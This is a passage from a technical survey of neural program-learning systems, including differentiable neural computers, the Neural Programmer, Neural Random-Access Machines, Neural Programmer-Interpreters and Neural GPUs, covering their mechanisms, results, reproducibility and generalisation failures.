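(1 − w(i) − w(j))·L(i, j) + w(i)·p(j),

where p shows which cell the machine wrote to last. The first term removes old links to and from the cell, and the second adds the new one. If the machine writes to cell 7 and then to cell 3, L(3, 7) becomes 1. A head that has just read cell 7 can then multiply its weighting by L to reach cell 3, wherever the two cells lie. Each read head mixes three weightings, one that follows the links forward, one that follows them backward and one from content lookup, and the controller sets the proportions.

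### Questions, maps and family trees

The question-answering test, called bAbI, consists of short computer-generated stories with questions. In one, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is. There are 20 types of question, with 10,000 training questions for each. Graves and colleagues trained each network on all the types together. The best of 20 runs, chosen on separate validation data, had an average error of 3.8% and failed (error above 5%) on two types. The best earlier system trained on all types had an average error of 7.5% and failed on six. The stories use only 156 different words, and the team notes that their sentences could easily be rewritten as links in a graph.

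They therefore turned to graphs directly. The network received a list of connections, each with a starting point, a destination and a label, and then answered questions about them. They trained it on random graphs of gradually increasing size, then tested it, without further training, on two graphs that people would recognise.

The network had to follow routes on a map of central London's Underground with 84 connections, such as "from Bond Street, one stop on the Central line, then four on the Circle line". It got 98.8% of random seven-step routes right. It found the shortest path in only 55.3% of four-step cases, even though the researchers had restricted its answers to connections that left the current station and, during training, sometimes let an optimal planner choose the moves. On an invented family tree with 54 connections, it inferred relations such as "maternal great uncle" with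 81.8% accuracy. The best LSTM the team found in an extensive search reached only 37% on the first and easiest lesson of the route-following task, after almost two million examples.

The researchers again worked out the procedure from what the heads did. While the network followed a route, one read head moved along the temporal links and retrieved the instructions in order. The other used the current station and line to look up, by content, the stored connection that contained the next station. To see this, the team had to train a separate classifier to translate the stored vectors into station names, because people can't interpret the vectors directly.

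They also trained the system by reinforcement learning to rearrange numbered blocks. It first received several goals, each a list of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2", then a signal for which one to carry out. In *Differentiable neural computers*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Wayne and Graves (2016) compare the stored goals to subroutines that the system can execute on command. The comparison is only partly right. The memory held more than the constraints, since a classifier could predict the first move from its contents with 89% accuracy, long before the network made that move. But the general method for turning constraints into moves was the same for every goal and remained in the weights.

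Separating memory from procedure had one practical benefit. The team trained a network with 256 memory cells on route-following, then gave it larger memories without retraining. The size of graph it could handle grew with the number of cells. A neural Turing machine or differentiable neural computer can therefore apply a learned procedure to larger inputs than any in its training.

### Unstable training and missing details

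Other researchers found these results hard to reproduce. DeepMind did not release code for the neural Turing machine. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) examined seven open-source versions by others. For three of them, developers reported that the gradients sometimes became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), which makes training fail. The others converged slowly or had no reported learning speed.

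Collier and Beel traced part of the trouble to choices that the original description leaves open, among them the contents of the memory before the first input arrives. Graves and colleagues had reset it to "bias values" without saying what these were. Five of the seven versions filled the memory with random numbers, one used a small constant, and one learned the starting contents as additional weights. Collier and Beel ran each option ten times on three of the original tasks and compared the median learning curves. Learning was fastest with the constant, 0.000001 in every cell, on all three tasks. The table shows roughly how long the alternatives took to get close to zero error, relative to the constant.

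| Task | Learned starting contents | Random starting contents |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times as long | not solved in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times as long | 1.35 times as long |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times as long | 5.3 times as long |

The most common choice was the one that failed on the simplest task. Collier and Beel report that with the constant, and with limits on the size of the gradients and the controller's outputs, their version trained stably and about as fast as the original. It was slightly slower than DeepMind's code for the differentiable neural computer, and both learned to copy four to five times faster than an LSTM.

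This is good evidence that the original learning results were real. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because a median over ten runs looks much the same if four of them fail. It also doesn't show length generalisation, since Collier and Beel tested on the same lengths they trained on. The differentiable neural computer also needed help with training, as Graves and colleagues found a curriculum essential for every task except bAbI.

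Some of the difficulty lies in the soft addressing. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, a 2019 conference paper, identifies three faults in the differentiable neural computer. Most importantly, content lookup compares the key with the whole cell, including the part the network is trying to find out, which makes the weighting noisy and flat. Freeing a cell marks it as available but leaves the old data in place, where a later lookup can still match it. Each step along the temporal links also blurs the weighting a little, and the damage grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step kept 90% of the weight on the right cell, only 35% would be left after ten. The paper proposes masking parts of the key, wiping freed cells, and sharpening the links by raising them to a power and rescaling them, much as the neural Turing machine had sharpened its shifts.

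### A learned loop, but no program text

The copying results show that gradient descent can find a short looping procedure from inputs and outputs alone. Nobody told the network where to write or when to return to the start, and the loop still worked on sequences several times as long as those in training. But the designers had supplied much of the procedure. The controller automatically runs once per step, and moving to the next cell is a built-in operation. The network had to learn when to use a handful of such operations and what to store. When the DeepMind team switched off the differentiable neural computer's temporal links, the network could not easily learn even to copy.

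The learned procedure is in the controller's weights, while the memory holds the data for one input. Rounding the heads after training, so that each one reads or writes exactly one cell, would make the memory accesses discrete but would not produce a program, because the cells would still contain arbitrary decimal numbers and a neural network would determine each step.

The older extraction methods cannot help much either. Even with only two intervals per number, the partition of Omlin and Giles would divide the states of a memory with 128 cells of 20 numbers each into 2²⁵⁶⁰ boxes, before counting the controller. A finite automaton is also a poor description of copying, because it would need a different state for every sequence it might have to reproduce, and there are 65,536 sequences of two 8-bit vectors alone. The four-line pseudocode is short because it can refer to a location and a step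 forward by name, and the controller's weights contain no such names. From 2015 onwards, several groups built in such names by giving the controller a fixed list of operations, in some cases with a memory addressed by pointers.

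## Networks that choose from a fixed list of operations, 2015 to 2018

In 2015, Google researchers built two systems that choose from a fixed list of operations. The Neural Programmer answers questions about tables, using operations like counting and summing. The Neural Random-Access Machine works on a memory of whole numbers, each of which can also be the address of another cell. In both systems, people wrote the operations, and gradient descent trained only the networks that read the input and chose which operations to use.

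### How the Neural Programmer answers a question

The Neural Programmer runs for a fixed number of steps, four in the published experiments. One recurrent network turns the question into a vector q, and another summarises the choices made so far in a vector h. At each step a selector combines the two and outputs one softmax distribution over the operations and another over the columns of the table. For the operations, the weights are

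softmax(U · tanh(W · [q; h])),

where W is a learned matrix and each row of U is a learned vector that stands for one operation. The columns work the same way, except that their vectors come from the column names, so the model can handle tables with different numbers of columns.

The steps pass information through a row selector, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each row, initially 1. In the first version, by Neelakantan and colleagues, "greater" sets this number to 1 for rows whose entry in the chosen column exceeds a number from the question, and to 0 for the others. "Lesser" does the same for entries below the number from the question. "And" takes the smaller of the last two values for each row, and "reset" returns every row to 1. "Count" adds up the row selector's numbers, and "sum" adds up a column after multiplying each entry by its row's number.

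One test question asked for the sum of column H over the rows where column C is greater than 50.32 and column E is less than 20.21. The trained model chose greater (on C), lesser (on E), and, then sum (on H). On an invented table with three rows, the program works like this:

| C | E | H | After "greater" | After "lesser" | After "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
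| 70 | 30 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 4. During training, each step uses a weighted mix of operations instead of a single one. Suppose the first two steps each put a weight of 0.9 on the right operation and 0.1 on "reset". The row selector is then (1, 0.1, 1) after the first step and (1, 1, 0.1) after the second. Combining them with "and" gives (1, 0.1, 0.1), so the sum is 4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 5.4. Because the correct answer is 4, the gradient moves weight from "reset" to "greater" and "lesser". The training example contains only the question, the table and the answer, and does not specify which operations to use.

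Neelakantan and colleagues chose the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Squared error had made training unstable, and absolute error had caused difficulties near zero, where its slope jumps.

The operations also restrict which programs are possible. "Difference" always subtracts the result of the previous step from the result of three steps earlier, so to subtract a count from a sum in four steps, the model must sum first and count third. A sum also leaves the row selector at zero, so the model must restore it with "reset" before counting. The resulting program is sum, reset, count, difference. Almost all of the model's errors on generated tables came from questions that need "difference".

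### Results on generated tables

Neelakantan and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 questions generated from templates. The training tables had 30 to 100 rows with entries between −100 and 100. The test tables had 120 rows with entries between −200 and 200.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Share of test templates seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| One column | 100% | 100% |
| Ten columns | 99.1% | 62% |
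| Five columns, varied wording | 89.0% | 31% |
| Five columns, two of them text | 98.0% | 31% |

All these figures were measured with hard selection, so they already include any discretisation gap. The results on unseen templates are the best evidence in the table, because the model could only answer those questions by combining operations in ways that did not appear in training.

An LSTM reached about 80% at best on an easier task, with a single column of four to seven numbers between −10 and 10. When the test numbers ranged from −50 to 50, its accuracy fell to 30%. The Neural Programmer scored 100% on this task. The comparison favors the Neural Programmer, which had arithmetic built in, while the LSTM had to learn it. But it does show the advantage of built-in operations, because once the model has chosen "sum", neither the size of the numbers nor the length of the column matters.

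### Real questions about Wikipedia tables

In *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016) then applied Neural Programmer to WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables. The dataset has about 11,000 training questions, and none of the test tables appear in training. They expanded the list of operations to 15, removing "sum" and "difference" and adding others, including operations for the largest and smallest entry in a column, operations for the first, last, previous and next row, and "select", which marks entries that match a phrase in the question.

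Real answers are ambiguous in a way the generated ones were not. If the answer is 3 and the table contains a 3, the model might have to count something or look the number up. In such cases, the training loss is a smooth version of the smaller of the two possible losses. If the answer is a phrase that occurs in several cells, the loss counts only the occurrence to which the model currently gives the highest probability. Training therefore reinforces whichever explanation of the answer the model already favors, even if it is wrong.

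A single model answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly. Averaging the predictions of 15 models that differed only in their random seeds raised this to 37.7%. The best earlier system, which searched for programs using hand-written rules, scored 37.1%. Two ordinary neural networks did far worse, scoring 8.9% and 4.0% on parts of the development data. An earlier check of 200 questions had found 21% of them unanswerable, for example because of annotation errors, so even a perfect system would score well below 100%. But the model answered 53% of its training questions correctly, so a good deal of what it learned did not carry over to new tables.

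This result depended on soft selection. When the team replaced it with hard choices and trained the model by reinforcement learning, the model learned nothing. They suspect the model almost never found a program that earned a reward, because each question had millions of possible programs.

The induced programs are short enough to check by eye. For "how many games had more than 1,500 in attendance?", the model chose "greater than or equal" on the attendance column, then "count". This gave the right answer for that table, but it would also count a game with exactly 1,500 spectators. For "who was the next appointed director after lee p. brown?", the model selected the matching row, moved to the next row, took the last of the selected rows and printed the name. Neelakantan and colleagues point out that this program works only if the name matches a single entry.

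### What triggered the choices

Such programs show what the model did to the table. They don't show which part of the question led it to do so. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, investigated this with a method called integrated gradients. It compares the question x with an empty question x′ and gives each input i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

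where F is the probability of a particular choice, such as the operation "first". The integral follows the gradient along a straight path from the empty question to the full one. The scores add up to the total change in probability, so each one can be read as an input's share of the responsibility.

Their trained copy of the Neural Programmer had an accuracy of 33.5% on the development data. It correctly answered "which nation earned the most gold medals?" with the program reset, previous, first, print. "Reset" selects every row, and "previous" moves the selection up by one, which drops the last row. "First" then keeps the top row, and "print" outputs its nation. The program never compares medal counts, and its answer was correct because the table was already sorted by gold medals. The word "gold" made the model more likely to choose "first", while "most" made it less likely.

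Mudrakarta and colleagues then gave the model empty questions, and it still produced programs, which depended on the type of table. For 68 tables, mostly medal counts, it chose the operations reset, previous, max, print. This program drops the last row, which is sensible for medal tables that end with a row of totals, as many do, but the model used it whether or not the table had such a row. On average, about 37% of the operations it chose for real questions matched those it chose for an empty one.

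They turned these observations into tests:

- On tables altered to expose any reliance on the order of rows, accuracy fell to 23%.
- Without words like "the", "at" and "is", it fell to 28.5%. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" had triggered the operation "next", and deleting it made the answer wrong.
- Adding "in not a lot of words" at the end of each question reduced accuracy to 10%, because "not" also triggers several operations.
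- Four phrases of this kind together, placed before or after the question, brought it down to 3.3%.

The last figure is a worst case, since a question counts as wrong if adding any one of the phrases makes the model answer it incorrectly. Part of the drop comes from adding any text at all, since two phrases without trigger words, "please answer" and "do you know", lowered accuracy to 27.1% by the same method. The test with altered tables is more informative because it leaves the question unchanged, and the model still lost almost a third of its correct answers.

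Readers could see the shortcut in the medal question because the network produced a readable program. An ordinary network would have output only the correct nation. But the rule for turning a question into a program stayed in the weights, where it couldn't be read, so a sensible-looking program for one question is weak evidence about the next.

### A machine with pointers

The Neural Random-Access Machine of Kurach and colleagues does not use language. Each of its M memory cells and each of its registers holds a distribution over the integers from 0 to M − 1. These integers are also the addresses of the cells, so a cell can contain a pointer, the address of another cell. Many data structures depend on pointers. In a linked list, for instance, items are scattered across memory and each stores the address of the next. A neural Turing machine has no natural way to store such a fixed location.

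The machine has 14 built-in modules:

- READ and WRITE access the memory.
- ZERO, ONE and TWO output constants.
- INC, DEC, ADD and SUB do arithmetic, wrapping around at M.
- LESS-THAN, LESS-OR-EQUAL-THAN and EQUALITY-TEST output 1 for true and 0 for false.
- MIN and MAX output the smaller or larger of two numbers.

At each step, the controller of this machine outputs a whole circuit of modules, whereas the Neural Programmer chooses a single operation. The modules run in a fixed order, with READ first and WRITE last. Each module has two inputs, each a soft selection among the registers and the outputs of earlier modules, so a single step can fetch a number, change it and store it somewhere else. At the end of the step, every register receives a new value, softly selected from the old register values and all the module outputs. With 14 modules and four registers, the controller makes 32 soft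 choices per step, two for each module and one for each register.

The memory is an M × M table whose row i is the distribution for cell i. If p(i) is the probability that a pointer refers to cell i, READ returns

P(value = v) = Σᵢ p(i) · M(i, v).

If cell 0 holds a 2, cell 1 holds a 0, and the pointer is 80% on cell 0 and 20% on cell 1, READ returns a 2 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. It does this by multiplying the transposed memory table by the pointer vector p. This takes M² multiplications, because each of the M possible values needs M products, so a memory of 1,000 cells needs a million. After discretisation, the pointer selects a single cell and READ is one lookup, however large the memory. Kurach and colleagues left out lookup by content because it would have to search the memory every time.

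WRITE sets cell i to a weighted average of its old distribution, with weight 1 − p(i), and the new one, with weight p(i).

The controller also learns when to stop. After each step t it outputs a probability fₜ of finishing, so the chance that the run ends at step t is fₜ multiplied by (1 − fᵢ) for every earlier step i. A run that reaches the maximum number of steps ends there. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct memory contents, averaged over the possible stopping times.

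### The learned copying circuit

Kurach and colleagues published a full trace of a small machine with 12 memory cells and four registers as it copies an array. The memory starts as 6, 2, 10, 6, 8, 9, followed by six zeros. The 6 in cell 0 is the address where the copy should begin, and cells 1 to 5 hold the items to copy. All registers start at 0.

In the first step, the machine reads the 6 in cell 0 and writes it back to the same cell. This changes nothing, but the machine has to write something because every module runs at every step. It also sets register r₂ to 5, the distance between the original and the copy, and r₄ to 1, the address of the first item. It does not use register r₁.

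From the second step on, the controller outputs the same circuit every time:

1. Read the item at address r₄.
2. Write it to address r₄ + r₂.
3. Set r₃ to the old value of r₄, and r₄ to the smaller of r₃ + 1 and r₂, using the old r₃.

These rules reproduce every register value in the trace, which begins like this:

| Step | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | Item read | Written to cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
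| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The program is correct, but it copies every item twice because the two registers take turns advancing. The limit in the third rule stops the machine from reading past the array only because, in every copying example, the destination begins directly after the array, which makes the distance r₂ equal to the address of the last item. If the destination were further away, the circuit would still copy the array correctly, but it would go on to copy the cells after it.

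A reader can find such things only because the circuit is explicit. Unlike the pseudocode for the neural Turing machine, the circuit comes directly from the controller's outputs, and anyone can run it by hand.

### Ten tasks

The copying task was one of ten. Here "size" means the length of the array or list, or the number of nodes in the tree.

| Task | What the machine must do | Largest size in training | Training error | Larger inputs | After discretisation |
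|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Return item k of an array | 20 | 0 | perfect | same outputs |
| Increment | Add 1 to every item | 15 | 0 | perfect | same outputs |
| Copy | Copy an array to a given address | 15 | 0 | perfect | same outputs |
| Reverse | Copy it in reverse order | 15 | 0 | perfect | same outputs |
| Swap | Exchange two items | 20 | 0 | perfect | same outputs |
| Permutation | Reorder an array as another array specifies | 6 | 0 | almost perfect | same outputs |
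| ListK | Find item k of a linked list | 10 | 0 | strong | error of 70% or more |
| ListSearch | Find a value in a linked list | 6 | 0 | weak | error of 70% or more |
| Merge | Merge two sorted arrays | 10 in total | 1% | weak | error of 70% or more |
| WalkBST | Follow a path of left and right turns down a tree | 10 | 0.3% | strong | error of 70% or more |

On the first five tasks, many different settings led to a solution. For each of these tasks, Kurach and colleagues took a model with zero training error and gave it more memory and more steps. Each model made no errors on inputs up to size 50, the largest they could test. The other five tasks required an extensive search for settings that worked.

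The last column of the table contains some of the first measurements of a discretisation gap in a system of this kind. Kurach and colleagues had expected training to produce nearly discrete solutions by itself, because any vagueness inside the machine should spread to the output and increase the loss. That held for six tasks but failed badly for four. In two of those four, ListK and WalkBST, the soft versions had low error on inputs at least twice as large as those in training, so they had evidently learned something general, yet the hard versions were useless. Length generalisation therefore does not prove that a soft model contains a discrete program.

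The team's error measure helps explain how a soft model can appear perfect. At the end of each run, they rounded each output cell to its most probable value and compared it with the target. A model can therefore score zero errors even if its probabilities stay spread over several values throughout the run, as long as the correct value ends up slightly more probable than any other. Discretisation is a much harsher test because it rounds every choice during the run.

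The soft controller may also have had information that the hard one lacks. A probability of 0.3 that a register holds zero can carry information about earlier steps in the run, whereas after discretisation the controller receives only 0 or 1. Kurach and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggested adding a penalty for vague register and memory values late in training, which might have closed the gap.

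### Gradient noise and the entropy bonus

Training on the hard tasks was also erratic. The error often jumped from a few per cent to around 70% within one pass through the data. This is consistent with the low success rate across random seeds, about 11% with gradient noise and 1% without.

Gradient noise means adding a random number to every entry of the gradient at each training step. Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, drew these numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance that shrinks with the step number t:

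σ² = η / (1 + t)^0.55.

With η = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is 1 at the start, 0.28 after 100 steps and 0.08 after 10,000. The noise therefore weakens as training moves from searching for a program to refining one.

Noise might help because the gradient of a soft choice contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives an operation. When the model has almost ruled out the right operation, this factor is close to zero and the gradient barely changes the model's scores, but random steps can still move them. The clearest demonstration of this effect comes from a different kind of network, a 20-layer one trained to recognise handwritten digits. All its weights started at zero, where the gradient provides no useful signal. The best of 40 runs reached 11.4% accuracy without noise, about what guessing would give, and the best run with noise reached 94.5%. When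 the network started from carefully chosen random weights, noise made practically no difference.

Good starting weights are harder to find for a network that has to operate a set of discrete modules, and there the noise did help:

- For the Neural Programmer on single-column tables, the researchers tried 72 settings with three seeds each. One run out of 216 reached 100% accuracy without noise, and nine did with it.
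- For the Neural Random-Access Machine on ListK, they ran 100 seeds with each of the three best settings. The share that reached 100% accuracy rose from 1% to 5%, from 0% to 22% and from 3% to 7%.
- For the Neural GPU, a network that learned binary multiplication, the number of runs with less than 1% error rose from 28 to 58 out of 7,290.

Most combinations of settings and seeds failed to reach the Neural Programmer's perfect score on its simplest dataset, with or without noise. The average for ListK was 11.3% with noise and 1.3% without, which closely matches the figures that Kurach and colleagues give for their machine. But the benefit depended heavily on the settings, and the one that never worked without noise became the best with it.

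The entropy bonus deals with the same problem earlier. For each distribution the controller outputs, Kurach and colleagues subtracted a multiple of its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, from the loss. With two options, the entropy is 0.69 if the weights are equal and 0.06 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. The bonus thus lowers the loss more when the weights are spread out, which stops the controller from settling on a pointer before it has tried others.

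The entropy bonus does little to reverse a choice that has already collapsed onto one operation, because its own gradient also contains the factor p(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to the scores is about five times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.2. The bonus also favours spread-out probabilities, which can cause errors when the network is discretised, so its weight has to shrink towards zero during training. Kurach and colleagues give no results without the bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

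Neither technique made training reliable. On ListK, almost nine out of ten runs with noise still failed, and Gaunt and colleagues later proved that, with a similar kind of smoothing, even a simple problem can have exponentially many points where gradient descent gets stuck. In a short article about their machine, Kurach and colleagues defend training networks on tasks that people can already program, because a network that can learn sophisticated algorithms should also find solutions to problems that nobody knows how to solve. To do that, the network must be able to learn from answers alone. Other researchers dropped this requirement and trained networks on a record of every correct step.

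## Learning from execution traces and from answers alone, 2015 to 2017

In 2015, two Google teams used different training data to teach neural networks to add long numbers. At Google DeepMind, Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained their network on execution traces, which list every step of the grade-school method. At Google Brain, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, gave their network only the two numbers and the correct answer. After training, both networks could add numbers with thousands of digits.

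### Programs that call other programs

A Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) has a library of programs that can call one another. The library stores each program as an embedding, which is a learned vector, and a single LSTM called the core runs all of them. At each step the core receives the vector of the current program, three whole numbers that serve as its arguments, and a description of the data under a few pointers. It then outputs:

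- the probability that the current program is finished,
- a key, which the model compares with the stored keys to find the next program to call,
- the arguments for that program.

If the probability is above 0.5, control returns to the calling program. A stack holds the LSTM state of every program waiting for another to finish, much as an ordinary computer handles function calls.

For addition, the model works on a scratch pad with four rows, one each for the two inputs, the carries and the output. Each row has a pointer, and the core receives only the digits under the four pointers. The trace for 96 + 125 begins in the rightmost column:

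1. ADD calls ADD1, which handles one column. Since 6 + 5 = 11, ADD1 writes a 1 in the output row.
2. ADD1 calls CARRY, which moves the carry pointer one column to the left, writes a 1 there and moves the pointer back.
3. ADD calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column to the left.

The same steps apply to the next column, where 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. In the last column, 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so there is nothing to carry and ADD1 doesn't call CARRY. The output row then reads 221.

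During training, the loss at each step is

−log P(correct next program) − log P(correct arguments) − log P(correct decision to stop or go on).

The trace supplies all three targets, so gradient descent doesn't have to find the sequence of operations from an error in the final answer. The model also needs no soft selection among programs, because it loads the program given in the trace during training and the one whose key matches best at test time. It therefore never runs a mixture of programs that would have to be rounded after training.

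Reed and de Freitas also taught the NPI bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through an array and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. After training on 64 traces for each length from 2 to 20, the NPI could sort arrays of up to about 60 numbers. On longer arrays, its sweeps took the wrong number of steps. An ordinary LSTM trained on the same 1,216 examples failed beyond length 25. On arrays of exactly 20 numbers, the NPI sorted almost perfectly after 8 examples, while the LSTM needed more than 250. The number of examples understates the NPI's supervision, since the trace of a single 20-number sort contains 380 comparisons.

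On addition problems, an NPI trained on numbers of up to 20 digits made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. Reed and de Freitas also trained an ordinary LSTM without traces. It received the digits in pairs, starting from the right, and had to output each digit of the sum immediately. Given twice as many examples, it generalised to just over 2,000 digits. A version that received the same pairs but had to produce the whole sum at the end barely generalised beyond five digits. Much of the generalisation therefore came from arranging the problem so that each step needs only nearby digits, which the NPI's traces do but which can also be done without them.

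A single NPI could learn to add, sort, and rotate a 3D car model to a standard view using only the rendered image. Reed and de Freitas count 21 programs across the three tasks. The combined model scored 97% on ten-digit addition, compared with 100% for a model trained on addition alone. They then froze all its weights and added two new vectors, one for a program that finds the largest number in an array and one for a helper. The new program calls bubble sort and then moves the pointers to the right-hand end of the array. It worked perfectly, and performance on the old tasks did not drop.

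The learned program is stored partly in its own vector and partly in the weights of the core, and neither is readable. The sequence of calls is readable, but as with the Neural Programmer, it covers only one input.

### Recursion and a proof for every length

The sorting failures at length 60 suggest that what the NPI had learned depended on length. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, changed the traces to remove this dependence. In the original traces, ADD handles all the columns in one long loop, and its LSTM state carries over from each column to the next. In the new ones, ADD handles one column, shifts the pointers and calls itself. Every call starts with the LSTM state set to zero, so no call can depend on how many columns came before it.

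Other systems of the time could not have done this. Kant explains that the modules of the Neural Programmer and the Neural Random-Access Machine are fixed in advance, so a learned program cannot call itself. The NPI needed only different training data, with no change to its architecture.

For bubble sort, Cai and colleagues trained on 100 traces of arrays with at most two numbers, then tested on 30 random arrays of each length. Only the main program calls itself in the partly recursive version, while the two inner loops also call themselves in the fully recursive version.

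| Training traces | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 numbers | 90 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Partly recursive | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They saw a similar pattern with quicksort, which splits an array around one of its elements and sorts the two parts separately. Trained on only four traces of five-number arrays, the recursive version sorted every test array, up to length 70. The version without recursion sorted 73% of arrays of length 11 and none of length 70.

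On addition, both versions were correct on every length tried, up to 5,000 digits, after 200 traces of at most three digits. Testing alone could not tell them apart, but only the recursive version allowed a proof. The statement to prove is that

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V,

where M is the trained network, P is a correct reference program, and V contains every sequence of inputs that can occur within a single call. One recursive call to ADD involves only two neighbouring columns, and there are finitely many combinations of digits and carries in two columns. If the network takes the right steps in all of them and then calls itself at the right moment, it is correct for the whole number, by induction over the columns. Cai and colleagues constructed 20,181 addition problems that cover all the combinations, ran the network on them, and found that every trace matched the reference program. The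 original version has no such finite list, because a 5,000-digit problem can put its LSTM into a state that no shorter problem produces.

The proof applies to one trained network and depends on several conditions:

- A correct program must already exist, because it determines both the right steps and which cases can arise.
- The list V must be complete. If people overlook a case when they construct it, the network may still fail there.
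- The inputs must have the assumed form. For addition, both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, although Cai and colleagues note that a somewhat larger set of tests could cover the other cases.
- The number of cases must be manageable. With images of handwritten digits instead of symbols, it could be infinite.

They also had to simplify some tasks before they could verify them. In the first version of bubble sort, the network received the two numbers under its pointers, which created too many cases to check. In the verified version, it received only the result of comparing the two numbers, so a single array of ten numbers covered every case. An earlier version of quicksort generalised equally well in tests, but its extra functions complicated the analysis.

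### Learning arithmetic from answers

The Neural GPU of Kaiser and Sutskever has no library, pointers or scratch pad. Its name refers to the graphics processors that run neural networks, because it also updates many positions in parallel. Its state is a grid of cells, four wide and as long as the input, and each cell holds 24 numbers. The input symbols go into the first column of the grid, and the rest starts at zero. The network then updates the entire grid by the rule

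s′ = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B).

The symbol ∗ stands for a convolution, which computes a new value for each cell from the 3 × 3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere, and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The gates u and r have values between 0 and 1, and each is computed by its own convolution. Where u is 1, the cell keeps its old value, and where r is 0, the new value does not depend on the old one. The network applies two such updates, with separate weights, as many times as the input has symbols. It then reads the answer from the first column.

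The same weights can be applied to a grid of any length because every cell follows the same local rule. Kaiser and Sutskever compare the model to a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that update according to their neighbours. Such automata can multiply two n-digit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n, so a suitable rule was at least possible.

They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 examples for each length, and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. The best models made no errors in addition or multiplication. An LSTM with attention, which lets a network look back at any part of its input, got 73% of 25-bit additions right and none at 100 bits. It couldn't fit the training data for multiplication.

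Each of these results came from 729 training runs, covering all combinations of three values for six settings. Usually only a few of the 729 models worked without error at 2,000 bits, though many worked at 40 or even 200. Several techniques helped, including gradient noise. The most important one for multiplication was to give the network six separate sets of weights, which it used in turn, and gradually force them to become equal. Almost all the runs with this technique fitted the training data, while few did without it, and none of those few generalised.

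Low training error was therefore not enough to identify the few good models, and finding them required testing all 729 on long numbers with known answers. Averaging the outputs of five models partly solved this problem, since such groups almost always generalised perfectly on the binary tasks. The network never learned to multiply decimal numbers.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, measured reliability more systematically. For most variants of the model, they ran about 15 random seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted the runs with less than 1% error. With the original 24 numbers per cell, 70% of runs reached this level on the training data and 41% on much longer test inputs. With 128 numbers per cell, the shares were 99% and 53%. Most other changes shifted the shares by less than ten percentage points, too little for a handful of runs to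 detect. Removing dropout, a technique that sets random values to zero during training, raised the share that fitted the training data to 83% but lowered the share that generalised to 35%.

Price and colleagues also succeeded with decimal multiplication, using larger models that learned to multiply in base 2, then base 4, and then base 10.

### A carry that random tests miss

Even the models that passed these tests had not learned addition completely. Consider 31 + 1 in binary:

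| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the rightmost column, 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry. Each of the next four columns contains a 1 and a 0, so it becomes 0 and passes the carry on, and the sixth column from the right becomes 1. The last row is the output of an imaginary network in which a carry affects only the next three columns. The fifth column doesn't receive the carry and stays at 1, so the answer is 16 instead of 32.

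Suppose now that the limit is 20 columns, which is about where Price and colleagues found that trained models typically failed. In random numbers, a column starts a carry with probability 1/4, when both bits are 1. Each following column passes it on without starting a new one with probability 1/2, when the bits differ. The chance that a given column starts a carry that crosses at least 20 more is therefore

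1/4 × (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 4.2 million.

Two 2,000-bit numbers have about 1,980 places where such a carry could start, so roughly 1 in 2,100 random pairs contains one. A test on 100 random pairs would miss the fault about 95% of the time. With 100-bit numbers, only about 1 pair in 52,000 would reveal it. Adding 1 to a row of thirty 1s would reveal it immediately, but only someone who knows how addition works would think to try that.

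Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than that, and the resulting models usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30.

Price and colleagues then trained a decimal addition model with 1,121 different seeds and measured how long a carry had to be before the model failed half the time. The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models. Another 5.5% had limits of at least 33 digits, and the highest was 112. Finding a model that could handle 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs, by a rough extrapolation.

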